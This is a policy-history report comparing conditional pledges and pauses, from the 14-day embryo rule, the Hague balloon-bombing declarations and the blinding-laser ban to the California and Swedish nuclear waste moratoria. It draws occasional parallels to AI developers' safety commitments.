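The Nuffield Council's 2025 review found no study in which researchers had cultured a human embryo past day 14, including in places where this might be legal. Where it is legal, statutes cannot explain the absence of such studies. Scientists there may still respect the 14-day norm, may fear for their funding and reputation, or may be unable to culture embryos that long. The published record is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and only the first two are evidence of restraint.

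### Embryo models and a clock with no starting point

The Warnock committee had to decide when an embryo was too old for research, but it did not have to define an embryo, because everyone knew how one came into being. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble an embryo without using an egg or sperm. PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* calls them stem-cell-based embryo models, a term that covers many structures, some more complete than others. They could help researchers explain miscarriage and infertility and test whether medicines are safe in pregnancy.

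The original British Act counted from the day egg and sperm were mixed, which left no starting point when no fertilisation took place. The amended law, as the Nuffield Council paraphrases it, counts from when the process of creating the embryo began. This wording works better for unusual embryos, but it still applies only if what is in the dish counts as an embryo.

A model's time in the dish may also be a poor measure of the stage it has reached. Some models, known as gastruloids, closely resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days, past the limit, but generally lack other parts, such as the region where the brain develops and the tissues an embryo needs to implant. Such a model may be too advanced if the limit exists because something morally important happens when the primitive streak appears, but if the purpose is to protect a being that could become a person, a fragment that cannot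 develop into a baby may not need protection.

British law leaves these models outside the rules for embryos, and researchers rely on a voluntary code that PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, published in 2024. Australian law, by contrast, defines an embryo partly by its potential to develop as far as the primitive streak, however it was created. The Nuffield Council reports that interpreting the law to cover embryo models has effectively halted research on them there. Defining embryos by origin can exclude new entities that deserve protection, while defining them by developmental potential can restrict work that the law's drafters never considered. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) previews France's next bioethics law, which faces the same questions.

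The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to state that embryo models and embryos are legally distinct, to prohibit anyone from implanting a model in a person or animal for reproduction, and to let regulators try out lighter rules under supervision. It also wants safeguards against models that can feel pain or have awareness, if that ever becomes possible. Like the 14-day limit when it was set, this limit would apply to something nobody can do yet. It would be harder to enforce than a limit measured in days, because there is no agreed test for whether a cluster of cells feels pain.

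### Did the rule forbid only the impossible?

Critics say the 14-day limit never deserved its reputation as a restraint on science. One version of the objection, associated with the bioethicist David Albert Jones, compares the rule to a speed limit that no car can reach. Every driver will obey such a limit, so we can learn nothing about the law or the drivers from their obedience. On this view, Parliament called the rule a compromise even though it gave researchers everything they could then use.

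More broadly, Jones criticises the rule's moral basis. PET's *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* cites a 2011 article in which he explained that the Warnock report did not engage with when life or personhood begins. Warnock later regretted the report's language of respect for the embryo, remarking in 2002 that "you cannot respectfully pour something down the sink". She said the committee had meant only that nobody should use early embryos frivolously.

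The objection is right about the first 26 years but less persuasive about the rule's purpose. In 1985 Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research passed its second reading in the House of Commons and failed only for lack of time. The realistic alternative to a 14-day limit may therefore have been a ban on research rather than research without a limit. Supporters of the research kept it legal by offering opponents a clear stopping point backed by criminal penalties. The Nuffield Council cites an estimate that people in Britain donated more than 108,000 embryos to research between 1990 and 2019, and its own review found 121 published British studies that used donated embryos.

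Defenders can also point out that scientists obeyed the limit when it began to matter. The 2016 teams stopped, and in the decade since then neither the British nor the Dutch legislature has relaxed it. This is better evidence than the earlier compliance, but it comes from a small field. Only about a tenth of British fertility clinics recruit donors for research, and patients donated 675 embryos in 2019, down from a peak of about 17,000 in 2004. Few scientists could break the rule, and each needs a licence from the regulator that enforces it. Compliance would be harder to secure if many laboratories could do the work unseen or if a large market depended on the result.

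The disagreement is now about whether a new ability is a reason to change the limit. The Center for Genetics and Society compares it to the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which Americans widely ignored and eventually repealed, but not because manufacturers had learned to build faster cars. Similarly, better culture methods give no reason to move the limit if day 14 marks a moral boundary. But if the limit was a compromise between the value of research and public unease, as Warnock's own account suggests, scientists can fairly ask to renegotiate it now that it prevents research they could otherwise do.

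With a 28-day limit, Parliament would again be choosing a stopping point that nobody had reached. The longest human embryo cultures that the Nuffield Council cites reached 12 to 13 days, and the longest monkey cultures about 27. Researchers could try to use the days just after day 14 at once, so allowing those days would be a real concession. But the promise to stop on day 28 would not restrict researchers until they could culture human embryos that long.

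## Weapons bans agreed before the weapon worked

Governments have sometimes banned weapons before anyone could use them well, despite the worry that enemies would not give them up. In 1899 a peace conference banned dropping bombs from balloons for five years. By the time the ban came up for renewal, airships could be steered, and the countries that led in building them refused to sign again. In 1995 another conference banned lasers designed to blind people. That ban has no end date and is still in force.

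### A five-year ban on bombs from balloons

Russia proposed the balloon ban for the First Hague Peace Conference, which it had called to slow the growth of armaments. In the ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,1)*, the parties agreed not to launch "projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature".

Armies had little experience of bombing from balloons. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, a legal history based on the conference records, describes a failed Russian attempt in 1812 and an Austrian attack on Venice in 1849, in which the wind blew bomb-carrying balloons back over the Austrian lines. He found no record of even an experiment in the 50 years before the 1899 conference. Free balloons still could not be steered at that time.

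Delegates gave various reasons for supporting the ban. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands objected to "infernal machines which seem to fall from the sky" and predicted that balloons would one day drop gas on troops. The Russian delegate, Colonel Gilinsky, thought armies already had enough ways to injure each other. Others feared for civilians. Royse believes the ban passed because no country had to give up anything. He also suspects that Russia was really worried about steerable airships, which its own engineers had failed to build while France and Germany were making progress.

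A sub-commission first voted for a permanent ban on bombing from balloons. William Crozier, a US Army captain, objected that the delegates were "without experience in the use of arms whose employment we propose to prohibit forever". The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) quotes his official report, in which he argued that balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs might hit people unconnected with the fighting and bring no military advantage. But he expected the technology to improve. He told the conference that a balloon that its crew could steer might help to win a battle and would tend, like all perfected weapons, towards "localizing at important points the destruction of life and property".

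Crozier thought better aim would remove both objections to bombing from the air, that it endangered bystanders and that it was militarily useless. The speeches in the conference record show that he opposed a permanent ban, although one early commentator, A. Pearce Higgins, credited him with seeking one. France, Britain and Romania also opposed a permanent ban. Gilinsky asked for a ban of at least ten years, then accepted five so that the vote would be unanimous.

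The Americans also had an interest in keeping their options open. Their government had given the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 to build an aeroplane that could carry a person, and Royse thinks such experiments help to explain Crozier's request. White (1912), who led the delegation, summarised its instructions in *The First Hague Conference*. They expressed doubt that it was wise to restrain American inventors, and that a ban on new weapons would work given the temptations nations face in wartime. The second doubt concerns time inconsistency, a problem that economists described formally many decades later.

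Crozier's argument suggested lifting the ban once crews could aim their bombs, but the delegates wrote an end date into the declaration instead. If they had promised not to bomb from the air until crews could reliably hit military targets, states would have argued endlessly about whether anyone had met that condition. A date seemed to leave nothing to argue about, but it also meant that the ban would end even if bombing still endangered everyone nearby.

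The ban's expiry date was unclear because the text did not specify when the five years began. Royse dates the expiry to 1904, five years after signature. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* gives 4 September 1905, five years after the first ratifications. China ratified in November 1904, after the ban had expired by Royse's dating.

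Russia and Japan, which had both ratified the declaration, were at war for most of the disputed period. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission lists Japan's use of balloons in that war as bombing that violated the declaration. Royse, who studied the question in more detail, found no known attempt at aerial bombardment in any war between the two Hague conferences. Even if he is right, this is little evidence that the declaration restrained either army, because neither had a dirigible and a free balloon sent over enemy lines was almost certain to be captured.

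### The renewal of 1907

By the time the Second Hague Peace Conference met in June 1907, two great powers had dirigibles in their armed forces. French trials in 1905 had shown that an airship could drop bombs. Artillery could reach about 12 miles, and Royse explains that airships were expected to extend that range to hundreds. Aeroplanes were improving quickly, but their military value was still uncertain.

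The new declaration repeated the old one almost word for word but changed its term. The official British text, the FCDO's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910), extends the ban "to the close of the Third Peace Conference". Delegates expected that conference in about 1915, but the First World War began in 1914 and the conference never met. The 1907 ban has therefore never expired, although its drafters meant it to be temporary.

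Only 27 of the 44 states at the conference signed. The table shows what the main powers did, according to the depositary's earlier list and its later one, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*.

| Power | 1899 declaration | 1907 declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ratified | Did not sign |
| France | Ratified | Did not sign |
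| Russia | Ratified | Did not sign |
| Italy | Ratified | Did not sign |
| Japan | Ratified | Did not sign |
| Austria-Hungary | Ratified | Signed but did not ratify |
| Britain | Not listed as a party | Ratified in 1909 |
| United States | Signed | Ratified in 1909 |

France was the leading air power in 1907, Germany had a significant fleet of airships, and Russia was rapidly expanding its air programme. All three stayed out of the renewed ban, although Russia had put renewal on the agenda. Britain and the United States, which had negligible military air programmes, joined. Britain also had particular reason to fear airships, which could fly over the navy that protected it from invasion. Germany offered to accept renewal if every other great power did. Royse cites the German legal scholar Christian Meurer, who regarded this offer as a polite refusal.

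In the racing models described earlier, only firms that are ahead or level will pause, but in 1907 the countries that were behind wanted restraint and the leaders refused it. In the models, a firm that is behind chooses whether to slow down alone, whereas a treaty would have held back the leaders as well. A country without airships therefore had much to gain from a treaty and little to give up.

France proposed a different restriction, extending the existing ban on attacking undefended towns to cover attacks from the air. The conference did this by adding the words "by any means whatsoever" to the ban. This limited the choice of targets, but every country could still keep its airships and bomb any defended town.

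### A clause that could release everyone

Both declarations applied only in wars between states that were party to them, and they stopped binding anyone in such a war once a state that was not a party joined either side. They were limited in this way because no government wants to fight under a restriction that one of its enemies does not share. The escape clauses in some AI developers' policies serve a similar purpose.

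But the clause released far more states than this purpose required. Montenegro, for example, did not sign the 1907 declaration. If Britain had gone to war with another party in 1910 and Montenegro had joined in, the two original opponents could have bombed each other from the air, even if Montenegro had no aircraft. A narrower clause would have freed them to bomb only Montenegro. The 1980 convention to which the blinding-laser protocol belongs has this kind of clause, so its parties remain bound towards one another even when a non-party is also fighting.

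This clause did not cause the failure to prevent bombing in the years that followed, because the declaration was not adopted widely enough for the clause to matter. The Centennial of Flight Commission describes Italy's bombing in Tripoli in 1911–12 as a violation of the 1899 ban, but that ban had expired years earlier. Italy had not signed its successor, the 1907 declaration, and Italy's opponent, the Ottoman Empire, had signed it but never ratified it.

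Early in the First World War, German Zeppelins bombed Antwerp. Belgium had ratified the declaration, but Germany had not signed it, and none of Germany's main allies (Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria) had ratified it. The declaration therefore never applied to the fighting between the two alliances.

The declaration did not apply in the Second World War either, since none of the Axis powers was a party. According to the Lieber Institute, the US Army still printed the ban in its 1940 manual but commented that it had "comparatively slight value". In 1942 the War Department announced that it would not observe the declaration. Britain released balloons carrying incendiaries towards Germany, and Japan sent about 9,000 balloon bombs towards North America. One of the Japanese bombs killed a pregnant woman and five Sunday school students in Oregon.

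The 1907 declaration could still apply to a war between the United States and China, which are both parties, as long as no country outside the treaty joined in. Balloons also have military uses again. Ukraine has used cheap, high-flying ones to carry explosives and drones into Russia, though neither country is a party. In an analysis for the Lieber Institute, Colonel Ted Richard recommends that the United States formally withdraw so that it can use similar weapons without being accused of breaking the law. He adds that nobody can be sure whether China considers itself bound by a treaty that an earlier government signed in a period of weakness.

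### The ban on blinding lasers

On 13 October 1995, states adopted a protocol on blinding lasers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina used to see fine detail, and stronger beams can cause bleeding inside the eye.

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Parties also may not transfer such weapons to anyone else, though the article does not ban building or storing them. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind corrective lenses, but not a soldier looking through binoculars or a telescopic sight.

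Armies may use lasers for purposes other than blinding people. Article 2 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Legal Tools, 1995) requires them to take all feasible precautions against permanently blinding people, including training their troops. But the protocol allows for lasers sometimes blinding people by accident. The wording still permits lasers aimed at optical and electronic equipment, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

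Unlike aerial bombing in 1899, blinding lasers were close to practical use. In 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, was marketing a portable laser that could damage eyesight, and the US Army had been developing one for soldiers to mount on their rifles. That January Michael Matheson, a US delegate, opposed any ban, arguing that the difficulties it would create for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". The text that states adopted nine months later did not restrict most of those lasers.

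Since then, no army is publicly known to have adopted deliberate blinding as a regular method of war. This suggests the bans have worked, but outsiders can't easily check compliance. The main ban depends on what a weapon's designers intended, and a laser built to measure distance or disable a camera can also blind soldiers, so an injury alone doesn't prove a violation.

### Why one ban lasted longer

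The expiry date, the most obvious difference between the two bans, explains less than it seems to. Any party could leave the 1899 declaration by giving a year's notice, so a permanent version would not have bound anyone indefinitely. The date did mean that governments that wanted to keep the ban had to persuade everyone to sign again, whereas under a permanent ban, governments that wanted to end it would have had to withdraw publicly. If Meurer was right that Germany disguised its refusal in 1907, it may have found an open withdrawal embarrassing. But France and Britain voted against a permanent ban in 1899, and insisting on one might have lost France as a party. The signing model also suggests that a state may accept a short pledge and refuse a longer one.

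Royse would attribute the difference to military value. He argues that no country has ever voluntarily given up an effective weapon when doing so would put it at a disadvantage. Conferences had banned poison, expanding bullets and bombs from free balloons, all of which he considers militarily useless. But in 1856 the United States refused to give up privateering, the licensing of private ships to raid enemy trade, because it had a small navy and might need such ships.

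This argument becomes circular if the only evidence that a weapon lacked value is that states agreed to ban it. The balloon case largely avoids this problem, because delegates said how useful they thought the weapon was before they voted, and several powers changed their position as airships improved. A weapon's value also depends on who already has the advantage. J. O. Fisher, a US naval captain who introduced Royse's book, tells how the inventor Robert Fulton blew up a ship in 1805 to demonstrate his submarine bombs to the British government. Britain won the battle of Trafalgar six days later and soon lost interest in the bombs. A British admiral had already called the prime minister a fool for encouraging a kind of warfare that a country in command of the seas did not want. Britain's support for the balloon ban a century later fits the same pattern.

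How much a military gives up under a ban also depends on whether it has substitutes. In 1907, only aircraft seemed likely to be able to strike hundreds of miles behind an enemy's lines. A commander without blinding lasers gives up much less, because he or she can still shoot enemy soldiers or use lawful lasers against their equipment.

The effect of stigma is harder to assess. Many people find deliberate blinding especially cruel, which may have helped the laser ban survive. But delegates in 1899 also condemned aerial bombing in moral terms, and Poortugael compared it to perfidy, or treacherous conduct in war. Eight years later, the leading air powers still refused to renew the ban. The stigma against blinding may be more durable because it concerns a particular injury, whereas an aircraft can bomb either a fort or a school.

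The laser protocol's narrow wording probably also made it easier to keep. The balloon ban's reference to "other new methods" covered aeroplanes, which nobody had yet flown, so states gave up more by keeping the ban with each advance in aviation. The laser protocol covers only weapons designed for one purpose, so improvements in other military lasers add little to what states give up by keeping it. Its narrow scope also means that it protects fewer people.

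The two bans differ in all five respects, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The two balloon declarations are easier to compare because their wording was nearly the same and many of the same states considered both. Between 1899 and 1907 airships became useful, and the states that led in building them stopped signing. This supports Royse's explanation, although the second ban was also expected to last about eight years instead of five, which could by itself have discouraged some states from signing.

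The laser ban may also have survived because it was easy to keep, as Downs and colleagues warned can be true of treaties in general. The United States accepted the ban once the text protected the lasers it valued, and no army is known to have concluded since that it needs to blind enemy soldiers to win.

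## Nuclear plants barred until waste disposal is proven

Before California restricted new reactors in 1976, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had hoped to build ten nuclear plants along the coast, according to Christie's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act*, written for the Sierra Club, which supports the law. Fifty years later, nobody has met the condition for lifting the restriction. Sweden set a similar condition in 1977, and reactor owners there satisfied their government within about two years. The outcomes differed partly because Swedish owners could produce the required proof themselves, while Californian utilities had to wait for the federal government.

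### A milder alternative to a ballot measure

California's legislators acted because voters were about to decide on a harsher measure, Proposition 15. It would have allowed nuclear plants only if the legislature found, by a two-thirds vote, that their safety systems worked and that their waste could be stored with no reasonable chance of escape. It would also have required full compensation for accident victims, although federal law capped liability at $560 million. If these conditions remained unmet, existing plants would have had to cut their output to 60 per cent and later by a further 10 per cent a year. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) calculates that this could have ended nuclear power in the state by June 1987.

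On 2 June 1976, six days before the vote, the legislature passed three milder bills, which would not have taken effect if Proposition 15 had succeeded. Voters rejected the proposition by two to one. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* suggests that the bills may have convinced undecided voters that they didn't need the stricter measure, though the proposition's opponents also had about $7 million to spend, compared with its supporters' $1 million. British supporters of embryo research later used the 14-day limit in a similar way, to head off a complete ban.

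The utilities promised nothing in this compromise. The legislature imposed the restriction on them and kept the power to repeal it.

### What would lift California's ban

The main provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 25524.2*, bars the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear fission plant and anyone from using land for one. A utility may still apply, and the commission must process the application, but builders cannot install permanent equipment until the ban ends.

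The exempt units are Diablo Canyon 1 and 2 and San Onofre 2 and 3. Diablo Canyon's units did not begin commercial operation until 1985 and 1986, according to *AB 2647* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications. California therefore let new reactors start up almost a decade after it passed the ban, with no proven way to dispose of their waste. The exemption protected companies that had already spent heavily. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The California Nuclear Waste Act* (2013) examined a proposed ballot measure that would have removed the exemption, and concluded that the state's nuclear plants would have had to shut down immediately.

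The ban can end only after someone develops a "demonstrated technology or means" for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste and the United States approves it through an authorised agency. The Energy Commission must then find that both have happened and report its reasons to the legislature. Either house has 100 legislative days to reject the finding by a majority vote. If the commission re-examines the question and reaches the same conclusion, the commission can proceed after another 100 legislative days unless both houses pass a statute to stop it. A single house can therefore only delay the end of the ban.

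The statute states that no disposal facility has to be available when the commission makes its finding, and it allows a method that would let people retrieve the waste later. A federal agency could in principle satisfy its part of the condition by approving a proven method before anyone had dug a repository. People often describe the condition more strictly, as a requirement for a working waste site. For example, Penn (2026) writes in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that the ban applies until the federal government finds a place to store spent fuel permanently.

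A working repository abroad would not be enough to meet California's condition. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2021) reports progress on waste disposal in Finland, Sweden and Canada, and a successful foreign site could help to show that the technology exists. But California's commission would still need an American agency to approve the technology, and could not accept a foreign regulator's approval instead. Wisconsin's 1983 law, by contrast, allowed for a suitable facility outside the United States, provided it had room for the waste from the state's reactors.

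The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico does not satisfy the condition either. It is a deep repository that has operated since 1999, but it does not take spent fuel from power plants. It takes waste from the weapons programme that is less radioactive than spent fuel.

The Energy Commission has never found that a demonstrated, federally approved technology exists for disposing of high-level waste. According to the Senate committee, neither has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Federal law required the government to start collecting spent fuel by 1998. Congress had chosen Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site in 1987, which provoked opposition in the state, and it has not funded the project since 2010. The Center on Global Energy Policy notes that scientists nevertheless consider deep underground disposal safe. The lack of approval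 is therefore at least partly a political failure and does not show that the technology is impossible.

### Why an economic purpose saved the law

The utilities challenged the ban in court, arguing that federal law *preempted* it, meaning that Congress had reserved the subject for the federal government. Two federal trial judges agreed. One of the cases began with a nuclear engineer who had lost his job when a utility abandoned a planned plant. In that case, summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Pacific Legal Found. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Dev. Comm'n* (1979), the judge rejected California's claim that the law had an economic purpose and looked instead at its effect, which was to halt nuclear development in the state.

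An appeals court reversed both rulings, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The justices read the Atomic Energy Act as giving the federal government sole authority to regulate nuclear safety, while leaving states to decide whether they need more electricity, what kind of plant should supply it and what customers should pay. Seven of the nine justices said a state ban based on fear of radiation would be invalid, so the case depended on whether California had another reason.

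Reactors keep producing spent fuel, and utilities stored it in pools designed for short-term use. American plants had accumulated about 8,000 tonnes by then, and officials projected 72,000 tonnes by 2000. The state reasoned that without permanent disposal, the pools might fill up and force reactors to shut, leaving customers to pay for plants that could not run. A state assembly committee had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related".

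The utilities objected that the ban would end as soon as a disposal method existed, however expensive. The Court answered that nobody could estimate the cost until the government had chosen a method. The utilities also pointed out that the law had grown out of Proposition 15, which plainly concerned safety. The justices declined to search for the legislators' real motives. They thought the search would be pointless because a state could halt nuclear construction anyway by refusing each plant a certificate on economic grounds.

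Two justices, Blackmun and Stevens, agreed with the result but thought the distinction was wrong. Blackmun wrote that a state should be free to refuse nuclear power for any reason, including fear of a meltdown. Tarlock (1983) also approved of the result but criticised the Court for giving little useful guidance on preemption.

The economic argument saved the law but also limited how California could write the release condition. Proposition 15 would have had Californian legislators judge whether waste disposal was safe, whereas the law that survived left that judgement to a federal agency and required only that an approved method exist. If the state had set its own safety test for utilities to meet, it would probably have been regulating nuclear safety, which the Court said it could not do.

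Congress also came close to ending the bans without any progress on disposal. In 1982 the Senate, without debate, added a clause to a nuclear waste bill declaring that the bill itself satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The House removed the clause after witnesses warned that it would affect the California case, and the final Act left the decision to the states. If the clause had survived, California's condition might have counted as met.

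### How other states ended their bans

Several other states allowed new reactors only if the waste problem was solved. Concerns about safety, cost overruns and public opposition also contributed to these restrictions, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* The table shows nine states whose restrictions included a waste condition.

| State | Adopted | Condition concerning waste | What happened |
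|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 1970s | A state official finds the plant's disposal method safe | Repealed in 2026 |
| California | 1976 | A demonstrated and federally approved technology or means of disposal | Kept; study ordered in 2026 |
| Montana | 1978 | The state finds that radioactive material can be contained; voters also approve the plant | Repealed in 2021 |
| Connecticut | 1979 | A federally approved, demonstrable technology or means of disposal | Amended in 2022 to exempt the Millstone site |
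| Oregon | 1980 | A federally licensed repository, plus a statewide vote | Kept; a 2025 bill sought an exception for one county |
| Wisconsin | 1983 | A licensed repository, or a suitable one abroad, with enough room | Repealed in 2016 |
| Kentucky | 1984 | A federally approved, demonstrable technology or means of disposal | Replaced in 2017 by a requirement to plan for storage |
| Illinois | 1987 | A federally approved, demonstrable technology or means of disposal | Lifted for small reactors in 2023 and for large ones by a bill passed in 2025 |
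| West Virginia | 1996 | A national disposal facility that has worked safely for two years | Repealed in 2022 |

None of these nine restrictions ended because its condition was met. Legislatures removed or replaced six of them, and Connecticut's legislature weakened a seventh. Most of the conditions depended on the same federal programme, so when that programme stalled, nearly all of them became impossible to meet. The nine cases are therefore not independent tests of pledges that last until a condition is met.

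Kentucky's legislators kept a condition about waste but changed it from disposal, which nobody could provide, to storage, which utilities already used. A 2008 California bill would have done something similar. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* (2025), it would have required state agencies to consider treating sealed steel containers at the plants as an acceptable permanent solution. The bill died in committee. Changes like these can make a commitment look fulfilled when legislators have replaced it with an easier one.

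The reasons for repeal mostly concerned electricity and climate goals, not waste, and the condition on waste disposal was still unmet. Many states also wanted a share of the investment in new types of reactor, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. In the signing model, this is a rise in *g*, the gain from going ahead, which means that states gave up more by waiting for the condition to be met.

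### California reconsiders in 2026

California came under the same pressure. According to the Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), AI was driving up demand for electricity while the state struggled to meet its climate goals. State law calls for all electricity sold to customers to come from renewable or zero-carbon sources by 2045.

In February 2026 Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced AB 2647, a bill to exempt reactor designs that the NRC had licensed since 2005, which covered almost everything a utility might want to build. The eligible designs ranged from certified large reactors cooled by ordinary water to newer types that use other coolants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium*. The bill would have replaced a condition about waste with one about reactor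 design. In April an assembly committee voted down a narrower bill, AB 1757, which would have exempted reactors of up to 20 megawatts. Calderon then removed her exemption before the same committee could vote on it, and turned AB 2647 into a bill ordering a study.

The legislature passed the study bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it at the end of September. The California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026) describes the April version, which told the Energy Commission to compare the costs and benefits of new reactors, including the cost of handling their waste, and to recommend any changes to the ban. It also let state agencies evaluate nuclear power in their long-term plans while the ban remained. Calderon argued that this was necessary because agencies had left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 projections because of the ban. If so, the ban, which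 was intended to delay construction, had also discouraged the state from studying the cost of that delay.

Supporters of the ban reply that the original problem remains. Haakon Williams of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, which campaigns against lifting the ban, says in Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) that the country is "hardly any closer" to disposing of spent fuel than in 1976. Christie complains that neither of the original 2026 bills contained much about waste. Penn reports that many California lawmakers now worry less about storing spent fuel than about missing their clean energy goals.

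Williams also accuses the Trump administration of dismantling federal oversight of nuclear safety. Whether or not he is right, the release condition has a weakness, because California relies on a federal agency to approve a disposal method. If the state loses confidence in that agency, the Supreme Court's decision prevents it from imposing its own safety test. The Energy Commission and the legislature could still dispute whether the approved technology had been demonstrated, but they would have less room to argue that it was unsafe.

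The number of plants the ban prevented is uncertain. Sundesert, the last major nuclear project proposed in California, collapsed in 1978 after its backers had spent $100 million. In the PG&E litigation, the trial judge found that the waste rules made further investment an unreasonable risk, and that the utilities would revive their plans if the courts struck down those rules and some related ones. But the utilities later told the Supreme Court that they would not try again unless courts also overturned much of the state's ordinary licensing system. Even in states without a ban, American utilities largely stopped ordering reactors after the late 1970s because costs had risen and demand was growing more slowly than expected, so California might have built few new plants anyway.

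### Sweden makes the owners prove it

Sweden's condition also came out of a political compromise. Thorbjörn Fälldin became prime minister in October 1976 after his Centre Party had campaigned against nuclear power, but his coalition partners supported it. Parliament passed the Stipulation Act in 1977, which let the coalition postpone the choice. Owners of new reactors needed a special permit to load fuel, and to get one they had to deal with the waste.

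A plant's owner could meet this requirement in either of two ways. It could present a contract for reprocessing its spent fuel and show how and where the remaining high-level waste could be stored with complete safety, or it could show how and where the spent fuel could be stored with complete safety without reprocessing. The government would decide whether the proof was good enough.

The matter was urgent for the owners because some of their reactors were nearly ready. They set up a joint project called KBS, short for the Swedish words for nuclear fuel safety. Its first report, in 1977, proposed turning reprocessed waste into glass and burying it deep in bedrock. KBS-2 followed in 1978 with a plan to bury spent fuel directly. KBS-3, published in 1983, developed this into the design that Sweden still uses, in which copper canisters surrounded by clay lie about 500 metres down in crystalline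 rock.

Opponents and supporters disagreed about what these reports proved. Nobody can show by experiment that a canister will hold for 100,000 years, so a literal reading of "complete safety" would have made the condition impossible to meet. The two sides also disagreed about the word "where". The owners argued that they only had to show that suitable rock existed in Sweden, whereas critics wanted evidence about an actual site.

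In October 1978 the government decided that the first application needed more geological evidence, and the coalition broke up over nuclear power the same month. The owners drilled more holes at Sternö, in the south, without committing to bury waste there. Most of the geologists the nuclear inspectorate consulted doubted that the results were sufficient. The inspectorate's board accepted them anyway in March 1979, and in June a new government granted permits for two reactors. By then the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had led Sweden's parties to call a referendum, so the owners could not load the fuel until after the vote in March 1980.

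In 1984 parliament replaced the Stipulation Act with a broader law on nuclear activities. Owners now needed a disposal method that the authorities could accept on grounds of safety and radiation protection, rather than having to show complete safety. They also had to submit a research programme every three years. The government accepted the KBS-3 method that June and let the last two reactors start up. All six reactors that Sweden still operates received their fuelling permits under one of these two laws.

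The repository took much longer than the permits. In 2011, the waste management company that the owners had created applied to build it. In 2018, an environmental court wanted more evidence that the copper canisters would resist corrosion, although the radiation safety authority had recommended approval. The government approved the project in January 2022, and construction began at Forsmark in January 2025. The company expects to start burying spent fuel in the 2030s at the earliest.

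### Who could produce the missing proof

Swedish companies that wanted permission to run reactors could commission the research, drill the holes and submit the evidence themselves. They still had to persuade the government, but they learned from a rejection what to do next. In California, the utilities that wanted to build could not take the steps needed to lift the ban, because federal law made the Department of Energy responsible for disposal and the NRC responsible for licensing it. The utilities could lobby and sue, but a better canister design from PG&E would not have obliged either body to act.

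California's ban also put little pressure on the federal government, because federal agencies lost nothing directly while the state waited. The NRC had refused in 1977 to make reactor licensing wait until it was sure permanent waste disposal was possible, so utilities could keep building in most other states.

The Swedish arrangement has a weakness, because the party that wants permission to proceed also chooses what evidence to collect. An independent judge can correct for this, but in 1979 the inspectorate's board overrode the doubts of most of its geologists. An AI developer that must build safeguards before it can release a dangerous model is in a similar position. Under most current policies, the developer also decides whether its safeguards are good enough, a decision that Sweden left to the government.

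Other differences between Sweden and California may explain the outcomes as much as the wording of the two laws does. Sweden's owners had expensive, nearly finished reactors standing idle. California had exempted reactors that utilities had already built or were building, so the companies with the most money at stake had little reason to work on meeting the condition. Sweden's national government could also set the requirement and approve a proposed solution, while California, as a state, had no authority over nuclear safety.

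The two countries also chose their waste sites differently. Congress imposed Yucca Mountain on a state that did not want it. In Sweden, two municipalities that already had nuclear plants were willing to host the repository, and the waste company chose between them in 2009. This helps explain why Sweden is building a repository and the United States is not, but not why Swedish reactors started up so quickly, because their owners got their first permits 30 years before anyone had chosen a site.

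A credible plan was enough to meet the standard of proof for those permits. As worded, California's law might also accept a disposal method before anyone builds a repository, but this is untested because no federal agency has approved such a method. Swedish owners met their condition and went on to run reactors for more than 40 years, but by the end of 2026 they had not buried any of the spent fuel.

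## Scientists' moratoria on gene splicing, inherited gene editing and mirror life

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including some that laboratories were ready to do. The pause had a release condition, and the people who wanted to proceed could do much of the work of meeting it, as Sweden's reactor owners could. By early 1977 they had built the safer bacterium they needed. Scientists have since had less success setting conditions for editing genes that children inherit. Since 2024 they have also warned against mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make.

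### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. Scientists cut DNA with enzymes that leave sticky ends, then join a foreign fragment to a *vector*, a small piece of DNA that can replicate inside a cell. They put the result into a *host*, usually the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the foreign gene as it multiplies. By 1974 researchers had put frog and fruit-fly DNA into bacteria this way.

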